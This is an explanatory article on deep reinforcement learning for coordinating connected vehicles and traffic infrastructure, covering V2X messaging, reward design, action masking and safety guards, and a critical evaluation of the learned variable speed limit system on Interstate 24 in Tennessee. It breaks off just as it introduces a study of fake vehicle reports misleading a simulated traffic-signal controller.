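# Deep reinforcement learning for coordinating vehicles and road infrastructure: how learned controllers fail and how their actions are constrained

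## How reinforcement learning is used to coordinate connected vehicles and roads

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network's output changes something in the world or a simulation, the result receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Traffic engineers and computer scientists use the method to build controllers for traffic signals, electronic speed-limit signs and vehicles. Most training takes place in simulators because a half-trained controller makes mistakes that would be unacceptable on a public road.

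Many of these vehicles are connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves at least partly and exchange radio messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Coordinating them means making separate decisions fit together, as when one car slows so that another can merge, or a signal stays green until an approaching group of cars has passed. Conventional software already does some of this with hand-written rules. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give three advantages of using trained controllers instead: they compute decisions quickly, cope with growing numbers of vehicles, and can acquire cooperative behaviour that no one specified. They also give the main objection, which is that training a controller to achieve a high score does not guarantee safety.

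### What vehicles and roadside units send one another

The radio messages that connected vehicles send and receive are called vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. The US Department of Transportation's briefing *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) distinguishes messages between vehicles (V2V) from messages between a vehicle and roadside infrastructure (V2I). The infrastructure communicates through a roadside unit, a radio mounted near the road and often connected to a traffic signal controller.

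Most of the messages are reports that vehicles send about themselves. In North America, an equipped vehicle broadcasts a Basic Safety Message with its position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second, as Medam describes in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026). In Europe, a vehicle sends a similar message one to ten times a second under *EN 302 637-2* (2013), a draft from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It sends the message more often when its movement is changing and less often when the radio channel is crowded.

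Radio channel capacity limits how often connected vehicles can report to roadside units. *Age of Information Under DCC Rate Constraints for V2I Broadcast* (2026) models four signalised intersections in Kuwait City, each with a roadside unit that covers a radius of 300 metres. A car at 40 km/h crosses that area in 54 seconds. Each message occupies the channel for about half a millisecond, so at ten messages a second one car uses half a percent of the available time, and two hundred cars would use all of it. Vehicles therefore have to send less often where traffic is densest, which is also where fresh reports are most useful to a controller.

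A traffic signal broadcasts a Signal Phase and Timing message, usually ten times a second. According to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a joint programme of American road agencies, the message gives the current state (red, green, green arrow) of each signal group, meaning the movements controlled by one indication. It also gives the best estimate of when that state will end, and sometimes the states that will follow. To use this information, a vehicle also needs a second message, a map of the intersection that links each lane to its signal group. The end of a green is often uncertain. Where detector readings determine how long the green lasts, the message may give only the earliest time it could end. Much the same applies when a learned controller makes a new decision every few seconds.

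Vehicles and roadside units also report what their sensors detect. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) describes roadside equipment that sends vehicles the type, position, velocity and dimensions of each detected object, including objects hidden from the receiving vehicle. Such messages go out every 0.1 to 1 second in the European scheme, according to *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026). In a traffic jam, many of the reports are redundant because dozens of cars detect the same objects and each car reports all of them. A draft revision of the European rules from early 2026 would rank objects by their value to the receivers, so a pedestrian stepping into the road would rank above a parked car.

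A digital signature on each Basic Safety Message proves that an enrolled device sent it, but not that the contents are true. Medam points out that a vehicle with valid credentials and a broken or tampered sensor can broadcast a wrong position indefinitely, and its messages will pass every cryptographic check. A false report matters more once a controller acts on it without a person in between.

These messages inform decisions about signal phases (which movements get a green, and for how long), speed limits, merging and following distance. USDOT reports that in Alpharetta, Georgia, a system that extends the green for approaching school buses cut their stops by 40% and their travel time by 13%. On Interstate 80 in Wyoming, about 320 trucks, patrol vehicles and snowplows received weather warnings and recommended speeds on a tablet, and the share of vehicles travelling within 10 mph of the limit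 rose from 58.9% to 66.4%. To merge, vehicles can exchange positions and planned movements before they reach the end of a ramp. When following other vehicles, a car can react to braking several vehicles ahead that its own sensors can't detect. Platoons (lines of vehicles driving close together) depend on this.

In Wyoming, the message appeared on a screen and the driver decided how to respond. A learned controller takes similar data as numerical input and turns it directly into a signal change or an acceleration. US deployment of the radios is still at the demonstration stage. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes a $60-million programme in Arizona, Texas and Utah. The Texas and Utah teams demonstrated their systems in July and August 2026, using both carmakers' own vehicles and vehicles with add-on radios.

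### States, rewards and values

In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues explain the terms of reinforcement learning as they apply to driving. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a vehicle, a signal controller or a computer that sets speed limits along a motorway. The state is the full condition of the traffic at one moment, including every vehicle's position and speed and the colour of every light. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent. The agent uses the observation to choose an action, such as "brake" or "switch to green". It then receives a reward, a number that might be positive for progress towards the destination and negative for a collision. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and training changes it.

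What training tries to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead a controller's decisions take account of rewards. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward sixty steps away for about 0.002 as much. A controller that decides once a second with that discount therefore gives almost no weight to a queue that will form in a minute. At 0.99, the same queue counts for more than half as much as an immediate one.

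Choosing the reward is harder still. Traffic signal control aims to shorten travel times, but a trip's duration is known only once it ends, after many signal changes have affected it. In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers had mostly settled for ad hoc weighted sums of more easily measured quantities, such as queue length or delay. The policy then maximises the weighted sum, even where that differs from what its designers intended.

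Many algorithms work by estimating values. The value of an action in a given state is the discounted return to expect from taking it and following the policy afterwards. Suppose a signal controller's estimate for "keep the main road green" in some situation is 5. The controller takes that action, two cars on the side street have to wait, and the reward is −2. In the new situation the best available action has an estimated value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the experience suggests that the action was worth

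−2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

The old estimate of 5 was 2 too low. The algorithm moves it only a fraction of the way to 7, because one outcome may be a fluke (perhaps a lorry was slow to pull away). This fraction is called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the new value is 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.2, and a second identical experience would raise it to 5.38. The 10 used to calculate the 7 is also an estimate, revised in the same way from what happens next, so the effect of a distant jam spreads back through the estimates one step at a time.

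A table could hold such values if there were a few hundred situations. Real traffic never repeats exactly, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs the estimates. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its output moves from 5 towards 7, which also shifts its output for similar situations. The controller can therefore deal with traffic that did not appear in training, but an adjustment that was right for one situation can make the estimates for another less accurate.

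Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It runs the current policy for a while, then compares the return after each action with a second network's estimate. Actions that did better than estimated become more probable, and those that did worse become less probable. A clipping rule removes the benefit of changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, commonly about 20%, so that one lucky batch of simulated driving does not change the policy drastically. PPO then repeats the process with the updated policy. MAPPO is the multi-agent version.

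These methods are simplest when the agent receives the full state, but in traffic it never does. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the view can be blocked: a van can hide a pedestrian, a truck can hide cross-traffic, and a bend can hide a merge. Messages help, but the truck that hides a crossing car can also weaken the radio signal that would have revealed it. Other messages arrive late, older cars send none, and no standard message contains what a human driver is about to do. Control is therefore partially observed, meaning that different states can produce the same observation. For example, an empty approach and an approach with four unconnected cars look the same to a traffic signal that relies on messages alone, and it will respond to both in the same way unless its policy also takes earlier observations into account.

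Learned control can still reduce delay when few vehicles are connected. Zhang and colleagues cite one signal controller that did so, CAVLight, which combines what connected vehicles detect around them with a model of traffic flow. But the share of connected vehicles still matters when interpreting simulation results. In *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) found hardly any successful deployments of learned signals. They blamed over-idealised simulators, a problem engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap, and observations more detailed than a real intersection provides.

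### Learned features and forecast traffic

A deep network can learn to detect traffic patterns that nobody programmed into it, such as a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that moves backwards along a motorway while the cars in it move forwards. A speed-limit controller receives only a table of speeds, one per detector per interval. During training, lowering the limit tends to increase the reward when speeds dropped at one detector two minutes ago and have just dropped at the next one upstream. The weights therefore change until a unit in the network responds strongly to that combination. The unit's output is a learned feature, and later layers can use it much as an engineer would use a wave detector.

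The feature only has to predict reward in the training data and need not correspond to a real wave. If simulated drivers brake more uniformly than real ones, the network may come to depend on a regularity that exists only in the simulator. An engineer inspecting the network will not easily notice this, because the feature is unlabeled and spread over many weights.

A more basic limit is that training can only bring out patterns present in the input. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for traffic signals, begins with an intersection where two cars are waiting on the north–south road and one on the west–east road. A controller whose only input is the current queues gives north–south the green. But if four more cars will reach the intersection on the west–east road within 30 seconds, west–east should have the green, because it has five cars to north–south's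 two when those are counted. No amount of training would let a network infer the four cars from the queues, because they are still on other streets.

Navigation data can help forecast traffic, because a planned route with a departure time shows roughly where a car will be. For example, the routes of people driving to a concert can reveal coming congestion on a quiet street that could not be predicted from past traffic. FutureLight runs these routes through a simplified simulator that works lane by lane. A machine-learning model estimates how long each car will need for each lane, and the simulator allows for waiting at signals. FutureLight adds the resulting forecast to the controller's input, includes predicted congestion in the reward, and changes the value target. In the worked update above, the target consisted of one reward and an estimate for everything afterwards. FutureLight's target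 includes several simulated near-future rewards, followed by an estimate for the time after them.

The forecast is hard to keep current because it depends on the controller's own actions. Each signal change holds some cars back and releases others, which makes the previous forecast out of date, and training involves a great many such changes. A fresh simulation of a New York road network took 48 minutes. The designers cut this to 0.6 minutes by recomputing only the vehicles that a change affects and stopping once the forecast covers the period needed. They report more than thirty times faster training, and consistently better traffic performance than without the forecasts.

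In FutureLight, engineers decided that the controller should consider arriving traffic and built the forecast, but the network had to learn how to use it, for instance how many cars half a minute away outweigh one that is already waiting. The forecast is only as accurate as the routes it relies on. If a driver turns off early, the controller holds a green light for a car that never arrives.

### Several controllers learning at once

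*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2021) first describes a single signal in a closed loop with the traffic around it, then a network in which each signal learns its own policy while all of them share the same traffic. The second case is multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the natural approach for roads. The agents' rewards may coincide, conflict or do some of both. Demontis and colleagues give the example of ordinary cars that have to yield to an ambulance while still trying to reach their own destinations.

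When neighbouring controllers learn at the same time, they break the value update's assumption that the environment stays the same. For example, a signal may have learned that cars arrive from another signal a few hundred metres upstream in bunches of ten, once a minute, and timed its green accordingly. If the upstream signal's policy then improves and it begins to release five cars twice a minute, the downstream controller's estimates are out of date. If the best next value in the earlier example is really 6 under the neighbour's new policy, the target drops from 7 to 3.4, and an estimate that had been rising slowly starts to fall, although nothing about the downstream signal has changed. Once the downstream controller adapts, the upstream one faces different traffic too. The process may settle down, but it may also cycle or settle on a poor outcome, such as two vehicles at a merge that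 have each learned to wait for the other.

The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. The simulator holds the true state of every vehicle, so during training the value network, or critic, can take all of this as input, along with the other agents' actions, as in MAPPO. When a car has to brake because its neighbour cut in, a critic that receives the neighbour's position can attribute the poor result to the situation, whereas a critic limited to the car's own sensors would tend to attribute it to whatever the car did just before. After training, engineers discard the critic, and each vehicle or signal runs its policy on its own local observation, without a central computer or the delay of consulting one. In the work of Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, for example, the policy turns each vehicle's local observation into a reference speed and a steering angle.

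This kind of critic gives steadier scores, but the other agents keep changing throughout training. The critic's information is also unavailable on the road. If slowing down for a hidden truck earned a high score in training, the policy can repeat the manoeuvre only when its own observation contains some sign of the truck.

### Collision penalties and constraints on actions

The simplest way to make a policy avoid crashes is to subtract a large number from the reward whenever one happens. This works only up to a point, because the reward still trades collisions against time. Suppose that taking a tight gap at a merge saves time worth 0.5 in reward, and that a collision subtracts 100. Taking the gap raises the expected return as long as the chance of a collision is below one in 200. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers that threshold to one in 20,000, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.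 With a very large penalty, training can also easily end with a car that never enters a roundabout, because staying out avoids the penalty.

Training can also miss rare crashes. If a manoeuvre causes a crash once in 100,000 merges and training includes 10,000 merges, there is about a 90% chance that the crash never occurs in training and the penalty never has any effect. Even a policy that has learned caution well has learned it only for the roads and traffic in its simulator. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee note that learned behaviour gets worse on unfamiliar road layouts and in the move from simulation to real vehicles. They judge that collision penalties reduce collisions but do not rule them out, and conclude that a safeguard should not depend on how well the policy handles new situations.

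Engineers have four main ways to constrain a policy more firmly. One applies during training and the other three deal with individual actions.

A cost limit caps the expected total of some harm during training, separately from the reward. A policy for crossing an intersection, for example, might have to keep its average number of collisions per thousand crossings below a set figure, however much time riskier driving would save. Because the cap applies to an average, it does not rule out a collision on any particular crossing.

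Action masking removes forbidden actions from the policy's options before it chooses. For example, the policy cannot choose "change left" while another car occupies the lane to the left.

Action replacement lets the policy output any action, then replaces an unsafe one with an action that has passed a check. If the policy outputs "merge now" and the gap is too short, the vehicle receives "stay in lane and slow down" instead. Engineers often call the component that does this a shield.

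Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that satisfies a safety condition. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² and anything above 0.8 m/s² would bring the car too close to the one in front, the car accelerates at 0.8 m/s² instead.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups masking, replacement and projection as methods that can come with a safety proof, and distinguishes them by whether they act before or after the policy chooses an action. In practice, the choice of method often depends on the type of action. Masking is easy when the options form a short list, as with lane changes or posted speed limits. Projection suits continuous quantities such as acceleration and steering, where the nearest safe action is clearly defined. It also tends to interfere less than replacement, which can jump from gentle acceleration to full braking in a single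 step.

Without a model of which actions are safe, the three methods cannot provide this kind of proof. For connected vehicles, the model usually includes the messages they exchange. The safety filter of Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee sits between the policy and the vehicle and corrects unsafe actions by projection. Its guarantee depends on all vehicles sharing their states and routes over reliable radio links without delay. With a delay of half a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h is about seven metres from its reported position.

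## Variable speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee

Since 8 March 2024, a policy trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first field deployment of its kind. The road has eight to ten lanes, carries about 160,000 vehicles a day and has heavy stop-and-go traffic in the morning rush hour. Sign gantries span it about every half mile, with 34 westbound towards Nashville and 33 eastbound. Each gantry has its own controller, which chooses a new limit every 30 seconds.

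The system does not need connected vehicles. Roadside radar units measure the traffic, and drivers read the speed limit on signs, which they may or may not obey. A 2022 test on the same highway used 100 cars with learned controllers. The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) switched the signs on in June 2023, and conventional rules set the limits until the learned policy replaced them almost nine months later. This makes it hard to tell what the learning contributed.

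### What each sign observes and what training rewards

Each controller receives five numbers: the speed and occupancy at its own radar unit, the speed and occupancy at the next sign upstream (the direction traffic comes from), and the speed limit just set at the next sign downstream. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in the detection zone. The designers left out traffic volume after finding that it added little and could mislead the controller, because a low count can mean either an empty road or a jam.

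Each controller's action is a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers select limits in order, starting at the downstream end, and the signs display the new limits only after all of them have been selected. A controller has no direct information about traffic two miles ahead, but a queue there lowers the limit at the nearest sign, which affects the limit at the next sign upstream, and so on within a single 30-second step. All the controllers run the same neural network, so adding signs requires no new training.

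The reward comes from Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, the simulation work on which the deployment builds. It has three terms:

reward = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility

The adaptability term is −10 when traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30 mph, and zero otherwise. The safety term is −2 for every 10 mph of difference when a sign shows over 10 mph more than the next sign downstream, while most of the permitted reductions from one sign to the next earn a positive reward. The mobility term is (e^(v/70) − 1)/(e − 1), where v is the measured speed in mph, so it rises from 0 in standing traffic to 1 at 70 mph.

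Suppose traffic is moving at 33 mph and the downstream sign shows 30. A controller that chooses 70 gets 0.2 × (−10) for adaptability, 0.3 × (−8) for safety and about 0.5 × 0.35 for mobility, or −4.2 in total. If it chooses 30, the first two terms are zero and the total is about 0.18. The mobility term stays the same because it depends on how fast people drive, not on what the sign shows, so a sign can improve it only by influencing later traffic.

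The team trained the controllers in TransModeler, a commercial simulator that models individual vehicles. The simulation covered seven miles of the westbound road, with four lanes and a busy two-lane on-ramp. Eight signs upstream of the ramp had learned controllers, and seven others always showed 70 mph. For the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the main road, enough to cause a jam at the merge. The team then halved the inflow so the jam could clear. One run of the MAPPO algorithm took about 12.5 hours on a single desktop computer.

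The designers had only 5% of simulated drivers obey the signs, because they expected low compliance in Tennessee and wanted a policy that did not depend on cooperative drivers. The effective compliance rate may be higher, because a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind.

The team then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 signs, in one scenario with two bottlenecks and in others with 50% and 100% compliance. *MARVEL* reports a 63.4% improvement in safety over no control and a 58.6% improvement in mobility over the rule-based algorithm then in use on I-24. "Safety" means smaller speed differences between neighbouring detectors, and "mobility" means shorter queues. The team could not count crashes because the simulator did not produce them.

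### The mask and the guards

The American manual for traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between consecutive signs that lead drivers into slower traffic, so the signs may show 70, 60 and 50 in sequence but not 70, 50 and 30. The safety term in the reward strongly discourages violations. The smallest violation, a 20 mph drop, incurs a penalty of 1.2, while the mobility term contributes at most 0.5 in a single step. Zhang and colleagues still concluded that the penalty could not rule out violations, and added action masking.

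The mask removes every limit more than 10 mph above the one shown on the next sign downstream. If that sign shows 40, only 30, 40 and 50 remain. If it shows 60 or 70, all five limits remain. When a sign behind a queue shows 30, the three signs before it can show at most 60, 50 and 40, in the order an approaching driver passes them, so the limit steps down to 30 over a mile and a half. The mask does not restrict limits that rise in the direction of travel, because the manual's rule concerns slowing down.

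The 10 mph rule suits masking well because checking it requires only two posted speed limits, which the controller has, and no prediction of what drivers will do. The mask therefore works equally well if the simulator was wrong about traffic. However, it guarantees only that the sequence of signs is legal, not that a limit of, say, 50 mph is sensible.

Three further rules, which the team calls safety guards, can change the speed limit after the policy has chosen it. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for each.

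The speed-matching guard keeps limits close to the actual speed of traffic, so that operators can explain them to motorists. When the policy picks 30 mph, or picks 70 mph while occupancy is above a threshold, the guard replaces that choice with the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten. If the policy picked 30, the guard also caps the new limit at 10 mph above the downstream sign. For example, if the policy picks 30 while traffic moves at 43 and the downstream sign shows 50, the guard posts 50, which is below the cap of 60. If the downstream sign showed 30 instead, the cap would reduce the posted limit to 40.

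This guard can make the system less cautious. The policy may have set the limit to 30 because a queue was about to reach the sign, but the guard raises it to 50 because the cars at the radar are still moving. The team acknowledges that the requirement also rules out more unusual strategies for dissolving stop-and-go waves.

The speed-matching formula leaves choices of 40, 50 and 60 mph unchanged, whatever the traffic conditions. For example, when traffic is moving at 25 mph and the downstream sign shows 60 mph, the formula does not change the policy's choice of 60 mph. Speed matching also relies on the same radar as the policy, so if a faulty unit reports 65 mph and low occupancy in a standing queue, the formula allows a choice of 70 mph.

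The maximum-speed guard posts the smaller of the policy's choice and the local maximum, so a choice of 70 mph becomes 55 mph on a 55 mph stretch. A few stretches have a permanent maximum of 65 or 55 mph, and operators can set a lower maximum for roadworks.

The last guard removes single-sign peaks, which the engineers call bounces. If consecutive signs would show 30, 60 and 50, the middle one lets drivers speed up for half a mile. The 2024 formula replaces the middle limit with the lower of its two neighbours, giving 30, 30, 50. The formula in the 2025 paper uses the higher one, giving 30, 50, 50. The change may correct a flaw, since the 2024 formula can create a new peak. For example, it turns 30, 60, 50, 40 into 30, 30, 50, 40, where the 50 is now a peak. The 2025 formula gives 30, 50, 50, 40, which has no single-sign peak.

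The traffic management centre's own software checks the final limits against the constraints again before posting them. Before launch, the team ran the controller on live radar data without connecting it to the signs, and revised the guards until the controller behaved satisfactorily.

### What the override rate measures

Between 8 March and 8 September 2024 the system made 34 million decisions, affecting about 28 million trips. The team reports that up to 98% of the policy's decisions reached the signs without a change by any guard. The full results in the 2025 paper vary considerably with the time of day and the choice of gantries:

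| Decisions posted without a guard's override | All gantries | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Most of the gap between the two columns comes from the maximum-speed guard. The policy does not receive the local maximums as input, so on an empty road it picks 70 mph at a gantry where the limit is 55, and the guard corrects it every 30 seconds. It is reasonable to exclude these overrides when judging the policy, but without them the system would post illegal limits.

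The peak-hour figures are more informative than the whole-day figures, which include the night, when traffic flows freely and a limit of 70 mph is almost always right. In the eastbound afternoon peak, guards changed more than one in eight decisions even at gantries with the ordinary maximum, and speed matching accounted for most of the changes.

Masked choices do not count as overrides. The team's category is "policy with invalid action masking", so if the network strongly favours 70 mph but the mask removes that option and the controller picks 50 mph, the result counts as the policy's own decision. The table of overrides has a column for each guard but none for the mask. The 98% figure therefore does not measure how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

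An override rate measures how often the policy agrees with the guards, not how well it controls traffic. A policy that chose 60 mph at every sign, all day, would never set a limit above that of the next sign downstream, so the mask would have no effect. Speed matching ignores 60, and a row of equal limits contains no peaks. On the stretches with a 70 mph maximum, this policy would score 100% while giving drivers no warning of any jam. A policy that always chose 30 would score very badly but produce better results on the road, because speed matching would replace most of its choices with limits close to the traffic speed, much as the conventional algorithm does.

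### Simulated and real observations

In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the controller's real inputs differ from simulated ones. They drew 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak hour on each of ten real days. They computed the Wasserstein distance between every pair of the twenty sets. If each set is a pile of sand, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far.

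The simulated sets were very close to one another, real days were further apart, and the largest distances were between real and simulated sets. The simulator therefore produced less varied traffic than the road, and some real traffic fell outside the range it produced. The data feed also differed. Training used radar averages updated every minute, while the deployed controllers receive averages over the previous 90 seconds, updated every 30 seconds.

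The paper cites the override table as evidence that the policy is robust to this mismatch, but for the reasons above, the table is weaker support than it seems. It shows only that the policy's choices on real data mostly comply with the guards. The distance compares only what the controllers observe, not how simulated and real drivers react when a limit drops, and the value of the signs depends on that reaction. The simulated sets also came from the longer test road, not the seven miles on which the policy trained.

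### Earlier and more accurate warnings

The best evidence for the learned policy itself comes from comparing its warnings with the old algorithm's in the same traffic. Part of the corridor is a research site called I-24 MOTION, where 276 cameras track individual vehicles over 4.2 miles. For 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the team used the camera data to work out how fast a car would have travelled between each pair of gantries. If its speed would have dropped below 30 mph, the sign before that stretch should have shown 30 as the car passed.

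The learned system gave this warning in 88.6% of cases. The rule-based algorithm, which ran on the same radar data without controlling the signs, would have given it in 74.4%. The reported 14% improvement is therefore in percentage points. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% for the learned system and 1.7% for the rule-based algorithm. Both processed data from the same mornings, so weather, traffic growth and the presence of the signs cannot explain the difference. The team did not test the network without its mask and guards, so the improvement can only be attributed to the combination.

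In the same experiment, the learned system's success rate was 88.6% when measured against camera data and 98.0% against radar data. The radar averages had smoothed away some of the slow traffic that the controller missed, so testing against them hid errors they had caused. When the controller received camera speeds instead of radar averages, its success rate against camera data rose to 94.0%. Coarse observations therefore caused nearly half of the missed warnings, and no guard on the controller's output could have prevented those.

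To measure response delay, the team labelled 546 unexpected slowdowns, such as those after crashes, on radar plots from January to June 2024. On average, the learned policy lowered a limit less than a minute after the slowdown began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm, which is the reported 75% reduction. Operators also recorded 337 of these slowdowns, but their entries came more than nine minutes after the start. Some staff now treat an unexpected drop in the posted limit as an alarm and point a camera at the spot.

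Some of this gain may not come from learning. The old algorithm responds only after traffic has crossed a threshold for a set time, and operators told TDOT's evaluators that the new system had allowed them to cut this wait from three minutes to 30 seconds. A conventional algorithm with a shorter wait would also respond sooner, though probably with more false alarms. The team says it compared the learned policy with the latest version of the old algorithm, which engineers had revised several times to reduce the delay.

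### Crashes before and after

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26% and secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, by 50%. These figures come from comparing the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. Crashes at places and times where the signs were showing a reduced limit fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14%, while other crashes rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month, or 12%. For the year before, the team ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active.

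The 26% appears to be the sum of these two changes. The more usual calculation, dividing one ratio by the other, gives about 23%. Both figures are valid only if crashes near active signs would otherwise have risen as they did elsewhere. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 a month before to 42.3 after, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The result also depends on the reconstruction of the earlier year. If the reconstruction labelled as "active" about three crashes a month that the real system would have labelled "inactive", the same pattern would appear with no safety effect.

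The 14% fall in crashes, from about 221 a year to 190, could also be due to chance. If crashes occur independently, random variation would produce a change at least that large about one time in eight. The fall in secondary crashes, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, is probably too large to be due to chance.

None of these figures measures the effect of the learned policy alone. The policy ran for only 104 of the 366 days in the "after" year, and the paper combines the learned and rule-based periods to obtain a larger sample. *MARVEL* gives reason to expect smoother traffic under the learned policy, but this comparison cannot confirm it.

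Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, do separate the phases. They compare each one with the average for the same months in earlier years:

| Phase | Primary crashes, earlier years | Primary crashes, this phase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs live, new decision software not yet in use (June–September 2023) | 448 | 369 | −18% |
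| New software with fixed rules (September 2023–February 2024) | 827 | 822 | −1% |
| Learned policy (March–December 2024) | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% |

Rear-end collisions, the type that early warnings should prevent, fell by 23% in the learned phase and by 17% in the first phase. The learned policy therefore did much better than the earlier fixed rules, but crashes had fallen just as far in the signs' first summer, before the learned policy was in use. The phases also cover different seasons. Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 in the learned phase and fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

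Switching the learned policy on and off in alternate weeks would have shown its effect more clearly. TDOT did not want to deprive drivers of a possible benefit, so the evaluators never had a period with the system off. Lane-control signs went live on the same day as the speed limits, so even the effect of the speed-limit signs is hard to isolate. Crash records are also incomplete. Over about five months, 36% of the crashes visible on the MOTION cameras were missing from both the traffic centre's database and the one based on police reports.

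Comparing I-24 with nearby highways helps to rule out regional trends. In the year from July 2023, crashes on I-24 were 2% below their earlier annual average, while crashes on parts of I-65 and I-40 rose by a combined 13%. This suggests that the I-24 improvements as a whole helped, but the learned policy was active for less than a third of that year too.

Variable speed limit signs have reduced crashes elsewhere. The 2024 paper cites a Belgian evaluation that found 18% fewer injury crashes after such signs were installed, and USDOT's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal and injury crashes fell 22% in Virginia. The Tennessee crash figures are within the range of other sign systems, so the case for a learned controller rests on the warning and delay results.

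The large mobility gains from the simulator did not appear on the road. In the learned phase, average travel time rose from 21.9 minutes in earlier years to 23.5 westbound, and from 22.9 to 23.6 eastbound. The longest queues were about as long as before, and congestion lasted longer each day. Traffic volumes had grown by about 8%, so the signs may not have caused the delay. The simulation compared two algorithms under identical demand, but nobody has compared travel times that way on the real road.

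*Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) modelled a 5.6 km stretch of the corridor using MOTION data and estimated that optimal speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay on the days studied. This would require limits that hold traffic back before it reaches a jam, but the speed-matching rule largely prevents such limits. Holding traffic back could also set off new stop-and-go waves. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) describes a field test on the Dutch A12 motorway in which lowered limits dissolved some waves but set off others.

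### The corridor in 2025 and 2026

CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports that the system had made 70 million decisions on 55 million trips by its first anniversary in March 2025, and repeats the 98% figure. One decision every 30 seconds for each of 67 signs comes to about 70 million a year, so the system must have run almost without interruption.

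In a July 2025 evaluation, Castro and Barbour estimate that the corridor's $74.5 million traffic technology will return almost five times its cost over 15 years. Nearly all the benefit comes from avoided crashes, and a single avoided death accounts for $13.2 million of the $29.8 million in yearly crash savings. The estimate covers the whole project and uses crash data from July 2023 to June 2024, most of which predate the learned policy.

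Later summaries omit some of these qualifications. USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with the 14% reduction in crashes. That figure is for active signs in the year from June 2023, which began three months before any version of the AI system was in use. The version used from September to March followed fixed rules.

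TDOT plans to add toll lanes, which it calls Choice Lanes, to I-24, and the project passed its federal environmental review in 2026, according to WGNS Radio's *I‑24 Choice Lanes Clear Federal Review*. On 30 September TDOT and its private partner agreed commercial terms for a concession worth $24.8 billion, according to The Duck 93.9 FM's *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes*. A revised design from November puts the new lanes outside the existing traffic instead of between the two directions, according to Focal News' *TDOT's New I-24 Choice Lanes Design Shifts Toll Lanes Outside Existing Traffic* (2026). USDOT's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2026) also includes ramp metering, which uses signals to control the rate at which cars join the highway, among future plans. The toll lanes and ramp metering would both alter the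 merging traffic that causes many of the jams. The mask would still enforce the 10 mph rule, but the policy was trained on a simulated four-lane road with one congested on-ramp, so engineers would have to retest whether its choices suit the changed traffic.

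## Traffic signals misled by false vehicle reports

A traffic signal can rely on reports from connected vehicles instead of roadside radar, and a false report can carry a valid signature. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) tested false reports on a learned controller at a simulated intersection in Cologne. When the reports included cars that did not exist, the average wait rose from about 5 seconds to between 15 and 27 seconds.

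### The Cologne controller

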